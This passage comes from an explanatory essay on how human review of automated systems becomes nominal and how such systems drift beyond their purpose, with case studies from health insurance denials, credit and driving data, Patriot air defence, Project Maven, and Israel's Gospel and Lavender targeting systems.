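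Such a rule can even make a flawed system harder to challenge, because the organization can answer complaints about the software by pointing to the human signature on each decision. The reviewer becomes the obvious person to blame for a mistake, although her managers set her workload and a vendor set the ranking. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from Resume Builder, a careers company, that only 21 per cent of companies reject applicants without human review. The employer with 950 unread applications could count itself among the other 79 per cent, since a recruiter reviewed its shortlist.

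Niu argues that smoothly run organizations also hide their failures better. Using data on many countries from 2016 to 2024, Niu found that states with greater administrative capacity and more digital services had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Capable bureaucracies may absorb mistakes before the public hears of them, but the finding is equally consistent with their making fewer mistakes, because the data cover only public incidents.

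Dropping the requirement for human review would not obviously be better. A named reviewer gives a rejected applicant or patient someone to question, and she will occasionally catch a mistake. The problem is rules that require a human reviewer but leave her working conditions to the employer. Requiring her to read a random sample of rejections, or to have a minimum time for each case, would be easier to check than requiring her to exercise "oversight". It would also cost more, which is presumably why organizations rarely do it voluntarily.

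### Cigna's PxDx

The health insurer Cigna faces a lawsuit over a claims system called PxDx. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* filed it in a federal court in California on July 24, 2023, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges PxDx allowed Cigna's doctors to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Potter is a critic of the industry, and Cigna is contesting the case.

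If the figure is right, it is stronger evidence that the review was nominal than any agreement rate, because a doctor who gets through 3,600 claims an hour cannot have read them.

Signing off on claims in batches might be defensible if the claims were alike and a doctor had carefully examined the rule that grouped them, because reading each one might add little. In that case, the medical judgement would lie in the rule and in whatever keeps unusual patients out of the batch. A patient could not tell from the signature on a denial whether anyone had considered their case, and a court would learn more from how Cigna wrote and tested the rule.

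### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict is more about the tool's influence on reviewers than about how quickly they work. UnitedHealth acquired the tool when it bought naviHealth in 2020. It is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, the government-funded health cover that private insurers provide to older Americans. According to Potter, nH Predict compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of further care that person should need.

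A prediction of how long a patient will need rehabilitation can help a family plan for the return home, but it can also become a limit on the stay. Hilton (2025), in *Minnesota judge*, describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that internal documents set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to an average over many patients, an employee could depart further from the projection in any one case, but had to offset longer stays with shorter ones. Either way, an employee who too often followed her own judgement instead of the projection would miss the target.

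UnitedHealth rejects this account of the tool. It told Hilton that its staff use the prediction to suggest care and help families plan, and that only medical directors make coverage decisions, under Medicare's criteria. An Optum spokesperson was blunter in a statement to Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, calling it false that naviHealth is used "to make adverse benefit or coverage decisions". (Optum is the UnitedHealth subsidiary that owns naviHealth.)

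The company's statement and STAT's report could both be true. A medical director may sign every refusal, as the company maintains, while a target for the staff who manage patients' stays keeps most cases close to the prediction before they reach the director. The company's answer is about what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, whereas the reported target affects real authority. It remains unproven whether the target, or anything like it, influenced the medical directors.

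The plaintiffs in the lawsuit, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from its predictions. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

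Another patient in the suit, Carol Clemens, went into a nursing facility in December 2023 with a doctor's prescription for a month of therapy. According to the suit, UnitedHealth stopped her cover after ten days, when she could not walk unaided or say more than a few words. She lost an appeal and went home because she could not afford the facility. Three days later she fell, and she was soon in an emergency room with a severe brain bleed. If this account is accurate, the refusal is troubling, but one patient's record can't show whether a doctor or a prediction determined it.

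The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it has a "90 per cent error rate". Potter explains that the figure comes from the lawsuit, where it is based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. According to the suit, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals, 180 reversals and 99,800 refusals that nobody appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be far below 90 per cent.

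The low rate of appeals is itself a problem, because it leaves the original decision standing in almost every case. For comparison, Potter reports that patients and doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2023, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Appeals can evidently correct many mistakes, but only for the minority of patients whose refusals are appealed.

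A Senate investigation in 2024 provides evidence from outside the lawsuit. Hilton quotes its conclusion that UnitedHealthcare's denial rates "accelerated significantly once NaviHealth began managing post-acute care" (care after a hospital stay). According to Becker's, a judge in the case noted the investigation's finding that the denial rate for such care had more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suggestive, but naviHealth brought its own staff and ways of managing patients as well as an algorithm, and we can't tell from the overall rate which of them caused the rise.

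The court has so far treated the case mainly as a breach-of-contract case. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that he did so because the plaintiffs allege that the company described decisions as the work of "clinical services staff" and "physicians", with no mention of AI. He also excused the plaintiffs from completing the official appeals process, finding that it would have been futile.

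The plaintiffs have since argued, in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members paid premiums for a promised claims-review process and would have paid less had they known that UnitedHealth would substitute nH Predict. On this theory, even a member whose claim the company paid may have lost money by paying more than the plan was worth.

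A discovery order of March 9, 2026 may matter more than the argument over damages. Becker's reports that it requires UnitedHealth to hand over its analyses of the nH Predict program, the performance evaluations and pay records of its care coordinators and medical directors, and the names of those involved in refusing cover to 300 patients. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the source code, which would show how the program arrives at its predictions. That is a reasonable outcome in a dispute about nominal review, because only the personnel records can show what happened to an employee who thought a patient needed 30 days when the program predicted 19.

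In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group still denies the central allegations and any liability. It accepts that Lokken's care after the refusal went uncovered and that someone appealed on his behalf. It adds that the court has not certified the case as a class action and argues that it should not. Three days earlier, the magistrate judge had allowed the company to add the filed-rate doctrine as a new defense (Elkins, 2026, *Scheduling Order*). This doctrine broadly prevents customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator, and UnitedHealth is using it against the claim that members overpaid.

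The earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. At the September hearing, the judge extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps.

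## How a system built for one purpose is put to another

People can put software to a second use without changing its code, as the dispute over nH Predict's forecasts illustrates. This often happens with scores and detectors, because somebody has already paid to build them and their output usually correlates with something besides what their designers intended.

Building a prediction system from scratch is expensive. An insurer that wants to predict car accidents from its own data needs years of records on drivers and their claims, while a credit bureau can sell it a file on almost any adult straight away. The credit data is useful even if it improves only a little on what the insurer already knows.

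It is tempting to think that a score which works well for one purpose must work at least tolerably for a related one. Suppose a credit-risk score has a correlation of 0.6 with loan default, and default has a correlation of 0.3 with car insurance claims. With those two figures fixed, the correlation between the score and claims can still lie anywhere in the range

0.6 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.3²)),

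which runs from about −0.58 to 0.94. The score might predict claims superbly, or people with worse scores might make fewer claims. Its success with loans leaves the question almost entirely open, and only a test against actual claims can settle it.

### Credit records in insurance and hiring

American insurers did run that test. Lenders use a person's payment history to estimate the chance of default, and insurers found that the same history, weighted differently, helps to predict claims. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, reported that these credit-based insurance scores were effective predictors of claims on car policies. The industry's main argument for the scores is that this predictive power lets an insurer identify lower-risk customers and charge them less, and may let it offer cover to people it would otherwise turn away.

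The commission also found that Black and Hispanic consumers were heavily over-represented among people with the lowest scores. Only a small part of the scores' predictive power came from standing in for race or ethnicity. The commission's staff tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well and narrowed the gap between groups.

The scores passed the accuracy test, so the main objection to them is about fairness. Someone who falls behind on her bills after an illness has not become a worse driver. Nobody has settled why the scores work. People who are careful with money may also be careful on the road. Or people short of money may claim for small dents that a richer driver would pay to fix herself, in which case the score partly measures how much a customer needs the insurance.

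California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not let insurers use credit history to price car insurance, and Maryland bars it for home insurance. Many other states allow it but limit how much insurers can rely on it, for example by forbidding them to refuse cover because of credit history alone.

Employers look at credit reports too, usually in a version that leaves out the score. They hope to learn whether an applicant is reliable or has debts that might tempt them to steal. Evidence for this use is harder to collect, because an insurer can compare scores with claims on millions of policies, while an employer that rejects people with poor credit never sees how they would have performed. Losing a job is also a common reason for missing payments, so the practice can keep unemployed people out of work.

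The use of credit reports in insurance underwriting and employment may not be scope creep, because Congress openly approved both uses in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. But it did so long before insurers had automated scores, and letting an underwriter read a credit report is not quite the same as letting a formula set the price.

### Driving data

Cars now supply insurers with data more directly linked to accidents. General Motors offered customers a feature called Smart Driver, which rated their driving habits. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that GM and its subsidiary OnStar had used a misleading sign-up process, collected drivers' locations and driving behaviour without proper consent, and sold the data to consumer reporting agencies. Insurers then used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover, according to the complaint. The commission's order,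 finalised in January 2026, bars GM from passing such data to these agencies for five years and requires it to obtain consent for most collection.

Hard braking is better evidence about driving than an unpaid phone bill, but mistakes do more harm when the data is used for insurance instead of coaching. A sensor records a sudden stop but not the child who ran into the road. A wrong mark for that stop is a minor irritation in a coaching feature, but in an insurance file it can raise the price of cover for a driver who did the right thing. If the allegations are accurate, this was scope creep on two bounds, purpose and consequences, and the drivers entitled to approve the change did not know about it.

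### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system acquired its most dangerous feature, its automatic mode, largely because the software already existed. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the logic for this mode had come from. The engineer said his company had adapted it from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles.

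Safeguard's designers had good reason to let the computer control the engagement. They expected the system to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be little time to act and nothing friendly to hit by mistake. Patriot operates much lower, among aircraft of every kind, where its software is more likely to mistake one object for another.

Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise the shot before it fires, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence what happens next. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

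From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and Hawley says the Army became complacent after the war. It relied more on the automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about this, but by his account it had no effect.

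During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system encountered a very different mix of objects. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit at least eight. They also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people.

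The first aircraft hit was a British Tornado. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check the target again before firing.

This safeguard failed soon afterwards. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which made this in effect an order to shoot, but the officer did not know or remember that. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

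The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the campaign were against friendly forces. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. The proportion of friendly engagements was still high because there were so few real targets. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one.

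The automatic protocol made sense for a heavy missile attack with, say, 1,000 incoming missiles and 1,000 friendly flights. At the same error rate per flight, the system would shoot down an expected 0.05 friendly aircraft while making hundreds of justified engagements. The same software can therefore be excellent in one setting and unacceptable in the other, even though its error rate is unchanged, and a test that measured only the share of missiles it caught would miss the difference.

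The board blamed other failings as well as automation. The electronic system that identifies aircraft as friendly "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units also shared too little data, which left some batteries almost alone. Finally, the board criticised the operating philosophy, which was largely automatic and had taught operators to trust the software.

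An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gives another cause. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot's control officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The change of purpose had therefore weakened the human check while making it more necessary.

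After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Similar restrictions still applied when he wrote in 2017. The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army added oversight to its firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. Hawley welcomes these changes but says training was still too short for such a complex job.

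The Army knew that its crews were using the automatic mode, so this expansion was not secret. It still counts as scope creep if no one weighed the whole change, which included a new kind of target, a different firing rule, less experienced crews and many friendly aircraft in the air. Hawley's account suggests that the Army took these steps separately, and that the person who had considered them together was a psychologist with no authority over any of them.

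### Project Maven's narrow beginning

Project Maven has moved much further from its original purpose. On April 26, 2017, Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, signed a memo setting up a team to apply AI to military intelligence. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that the team would first work on software for "object detection, classification, and alerts" in video from drones, which were recording far more than analysts could watch. Work set 90-day development cycles and said that after several of them the team would move on to other areas of intelligence.

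Project Maven's first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, described modest goals that summer. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he said the software would start with 38 classes of object and might let one analyst do the work of two or three. He also said AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon".

But Work's memo also contained a much wider aim, to integrate AI "more effectively across operations", which makes it hard to use as a baseline for judging scope creep. Almost everything Maven has done since 2018 goes beyond the drone-video task, but very little could ever fall outside the wider aim.

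The journalist Katrina Manson, who drew on more than 200 interviews for a book on the project, thinks the narrow version was partly for show. In an interview in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she calls the original idea simple and narrow "in public at least". She told The Wire China that even internal discussions avoided the word "targeting" for several years, although the founders she spoke to had always had targeting in mind. One reason was that Maven began as an intelligence project, while choosing targets belongs to operations, and the team did not want a bureaucratic fight that might end the project early.

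People who built something successful may remember having planned it all along, so their recollections need some caution. If they are right, Maven's leaders always intended it for targeting but did not say so, and the expansion was no more openly decided than if it had happened by drift.

### From drone video to strike orders

Early versions worked badly. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. More than half its detections were wrong. Some skeptics changed their minds when, during a live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

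By 2018 Maven's algorithms were also analysing text, photographs, security-camera feeds and footage from blimps. Cukor wanted all of this to appear on a single digital map, where a user could click a dot to get coordinates. He had hoped Google would build it, but Google let its contract lapse after protests by its staff, so he turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company. The result became the Maven Smart System. In its $221 million budget request for Maven for fiscal 2020, the Department of Defense still introduced it as a program to "augment and automate" the handling of drone video.

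In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting. Two years later, the corps was using it to help Ukraine. Americans sent the Ukrainians the coordinates of 70 locations on some days and 267 on one day. They called these locations "points of interest", which avoided the word "target" and the suggestion that the United States was fighting Russia directly. The name didn't change what the coordinates were for, but it made the system's new function harder to see from outside.

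*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that by 2024 the corps' version helped soldiers identify and choose targets, then sent strike requests up the chain of command for approval. Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher who had watched one of the exercises, classed it as decision support. The label is accurate in that people kept the formal decision, but it also covers a system that finds the target, assembles the evidence, and delivers both to the person deciding.

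The most detailed public description of the current system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. A user selects an object that the software has detected. The system then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike through the same screen and watches the result. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

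Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated this sequence in March 2026. He called it "revolutionary" that one system now did everything from identifying a target to acting on it, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, which was slow and introduced errors, but each transfer also brought in another person who might notice that something was wrong.

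Maven next gained large language models. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and CSIS describes Claude as the model behind Maven's language functions. The military was still using Claude in the 2026 war with Iran, after Anthropic and the Pentagon had begun to dispute limits on its use. Analysts can ask the system questions in ordinary language, and the models can search thousands of earlier detections for patterns and help develop plans. In the four-function scheme for automation, Maven began by gathering information and now has a part in all four functions, though a person still approves strikes.

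### Who approved each step

On March 9, 2026, the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo making the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a permanent line in the defence budget. He set the end of September as the deadline. His aim, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), was to put AI-enabled decision-making at the centre of a plan to connect all the military's sensors, weapons and commanders. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's abbreviation for that plan.)

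The table sets out how openly each main step happened.

| Step | When | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling objects in drone video | 2017 | Work's memo, published at the time |
| Analysing text, photographs and other feeds | By 2018 | Partly foreseen in Work's memo, as "other areas of intelligence" |
| Helping to choose targets | Tests from 2020 | Backed by Army generals, without a public decision on the change of purpose |
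| Sending possible targets to Ukraine | 2022 | Done under the name "points of interest" |
| Adding language models | From late 2024 | Announced by Palantir; Pentagon contract with Anthropic in July 2025 |
| Ranking weapons and passing on strike orders | Shown publicly in March 2026 | Demonstrated by Stanley once in service |
| Becoming a permanent program | March 2026 | Feinberg's memo, which journalists obtained |

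Feinberg held the same post as Work, so he was entitled to approve the whole change from labelling video to directing strikes. The published passages of his memo cover funding, oversight, testing and faster integration. They do not compare the 2026 system with the 2017 task, and they do not show whether he considered the whole change or simply made permanent what he found in use. A classified order could have approved the change earlier. Outsiders are unlikely to find out because, according to Kraus, the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

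A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that permanent status could help turn Maven from a platform for sharing a picture of the battlefield into one for commanding forces, which the official called "fundamentally different things". The official broadly supported Feinberg's proposals but wanted far more openness about them. The Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's transition, citing operational security.

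Probasco gave DefenseScoop a less suspicious explanation for Maven's growth. She said that people liked it and that it spread because it had so little formal structure. She doubts it would have grown as quickly if the Pentagon had made it a program of record earlier. This is plausible, but the formal process that would have slowed Maven down would also have made somebody examine what it was turning into.

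Maven has kept spreading since the memo. MeriTalk (2025) reported more than 20,000 active users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Adding users does not by itself widen a system's authority, and planning spare-parts deliveries is probably one of Maven's safer uses, but more users do make the system harder to withdraw. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, which are therefore no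 longer available as a fallback.

### When the surroundings change

Maven's detectors also had to work in places that their training video did not cover. Most of the early video came from drones over the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that when the military tried the algorithms in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise tanks, could not distinguish intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, and performed poorly in snow.

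In these cases the detectors were still used for their original purpose, finding military objects, but they failed because the pictures had changed. The team collected new images and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. The scores recovered, but this work took time in the opening weeks of a war.

Developers met a related problem when they tried to adapt algorithms made for purposes such as finding tanks in satellite images to run on drones at sea. They collected many pictures of Chinese ships and had some success in recognising a destroyer. But a drone boat may have a single camera, which a splash of seawater can obscure. Manson told Bateman that fitting the software to many different drones was also very difficult, and that the effort partly failed.

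Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps handled a smaller version of this problem well. Probasco describes how they noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, told the developers, and worked with them on a better version. This method depends on people who know what the right answer looks like and have time to notice a wrong one, and both the people and the time become scarcer as the system gets faster.

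### Speed and rigour

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency is a comparison in Probasco's paper. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and is widely considered the most efficient in American military history. Because the exercises end with live fire at practice targets, they are good evidence that a small team can move information quickly, but much weaker evidence of how often it would hit the wrong building.

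Army leaders wanted to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to agree on every target, each would have 36 seconds.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. Some of that increase was surely due to planning. Interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson points out that the figure "doesn't have to be because of AI", although Central Command says AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day was therefore about three times as busy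 as the average, which would fit a campaign that opened with a target list prepared in advance.

CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It argues that people review and validate the software's labels, and that the system frees them from hunting for data. The argument has some merit. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering information and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could study each target for several times as long and still finish much sooner.

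Analysts will get that time if commanders use the hours saved for checking rather than for more targets, but the published goals are all about the number of targets. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying that language models raised the system's capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or about one every 17 seconds if spread evenly. The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Manson responds that the process leading up to that decision now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

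One of the soldiers she interviewed, an artillery targeter who had started out sceptical, described clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up on his screen. He had little way of knowing why the software had flagged them. His account can't show how common this is, and the targets may all have been genuine. But the validation CSIS relies on consists of clicks like his, and no one can tell from a record of rapid approvals whether he examined each image.

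The Pentagon has promised more testing. Feinberg's memo says that permanent status will "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but it lets officials change the timetable for any part of the transition that would delay delivery to the forces. By May 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran much of Maven, had begun formally accrediting AI models and had approved two, one of them from Maven.

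To show that greater speed has not led to more mistakes, the military would have to compare the mistakes people made before Maven with those they make using it. Manson told The Wire China that the team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy.

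## How more people are covered and penalties grow heavier

A scoring system can affect many more people, or affect them more severely, without any change to its software. Whoever runs it can lower the score at which staff act, or impose a harsher penalty on everyone who reaches that score. Lowering the score may take one edit to a settings page, and changing the penalty may take a memo, so neither feels like a large decision at the time.

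### What a lower cut-off does

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 20,000 are fraudulent. Software scores every claim and flags those above a cut-off. With a high cut-off, it catches 60 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the honest ones. The managers want to catch more fraud, so they lower the cut-off. The software now catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones.

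| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 12,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 1,960 | 19,600 | 17,640 |
| All flags | 13,960 | 37,600 | 23,640 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 14% | 52% | 75% |

The last column shows what the managers chose. They caught 6,000 more fraudulent claims but also flagged 17,640 more honest ones, about three for each additional fraud caught. The 52 per cent figure makes the new flags look more reliable than they are, because it averages them with the more reliable ones the office already had.

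The change is even harder to see in overall accuracy. Counting every claim, flagged or not, the software is right 99.0 per cent of the time with the strict cut-off and 97.8 per cent with the looser one. A vendor could truthfully report that accuracy fell by about one percentage point, although an honest claimant is now ten times as likely to be flagged.

In general, the share of flags that are wrong is

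(1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f),

where p is the proportion of claims that are fraudulent, t is the proportion of those that the software catches, and f is the proportion of honest claims that it wrongly flags. Covering new people can do as much damage as lowering the cut-off, because it changes p. Suppose the office keeps the strict cut-off but extends the software to another million claims, of which only 2,000 are fraudulent. Even if the software works just as well there, it will flag 1,200 fraudulent claims and 1,996 honest ones, so 62 per cent of the new flags will be wrong.

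The looser cut-off may still be sensible if a flag only means that somebody reads the file carefully, but the office then needs more readers. If the staff who spent an hour on each of the 13,960 flags must review 37,600, they have about 22 minutes for each. Their review becomes closer to a formality at the same time as most of the flags become wrong.

### Signature strikes

The United States loosened a standard of this kind in its drone campaigns with little use of software. Its early strikes mainly targeted named people on a list. In 2008 President George W. Bush let the CIA attack men in Pakistan whose names it did not know, if their behaviour fitted a pattern analysts associated with militants, such as gathering at a suspected training camp. President Barack Obama continued these "signature strikes" and approved a version for Yemen in 2012.

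A soldier in an ordinary battle does not need to know an enemy's name before shooting, and fighters without uniforms rarely appear on lists. But armed men travel and meet for many reasons. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too lax. It also reported that the administration counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later showed otherwise. This method would keep most mistakes out of the official figures.

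In January 2015, an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two of the group's hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Officials had learned from surveillance that al-Qaeda used the compound, but not that the hostages were inside.

Signature strikes greatly increased the number of people the CIA could attack, but presidents approved the change. Based on the public record, the strikes were a deliberate expansion rather than scope creep.

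### The Gospel

After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli military loosened its rules on when it could strike, while using software that proposed targets much faster than analysts could. One system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings and other sites to attack. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel helps it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. According to the NZ Herald, an intelligence analyst vets the recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets.

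*‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. One said that in his time, staff did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members, and that commanders approved a strike on a house that might kill five civilians only when they knew a senior Hamas commander lived there. He understood that staff could now mark the home of any Hamas fighter, whatever his rank.

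Software made this wider category usable. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its AI-based target centre produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. Someone who had worked at the centre said the staff believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. The Gospel cannot account for all of the increase. By the military's count, about half of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category the army had publicly defined in 2014 that includes high-rises and public buildings. According to the sources, the army used to attack such buildings only when they were empty, but the investigation found cases after October 7 in which it had not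 warned the people inside. Commanders would have made that change rather than the software.

### Lavender

Lavender marks people instead of buildings. Six intelligence officers who served in the war told +972 Magazine (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that it learned the characteristics of known militants, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, suggests what such characteristics might be, including changing phones or addresses often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

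In earlier wars, the officers said, a "human target" was a senior operative whom the army could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Staff investigated each one at length. After October 7, the army applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. The army had not routinely tracked junior members, so it relied on Lavender to find them. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

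That total depended on the cut-off. A senior officer the magazine calls B. described constant pressure to produce more targets. On days when nobody's rating was high enough, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The army also sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data already included civil defence workers. This would have made other civilians with similar phone habits look more like militants.

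The sources said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90 per cent were right. The army then allowed officers to act on its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes, but the real number could be quite different. Staff tested the system with the army's settings at the time, and people added by a lower cut-off would be more likely to be wrongly selected, as in the benefits office. They also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government and employed many people who were not fighters. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence research institute, says nothing indicates the army had a process for correcting the model during operations.

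B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". By his account, most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, which a check on the person's sex would not catch.

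### Permitted civilian deaths

The army also changed how many bystanders it was willing to kill. Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, up from none. For some senior commanders it permitted more than 100. B. remembered that the limit for junior militants fell to five after a week, which made it difficult to attack family homes, and then rose again.

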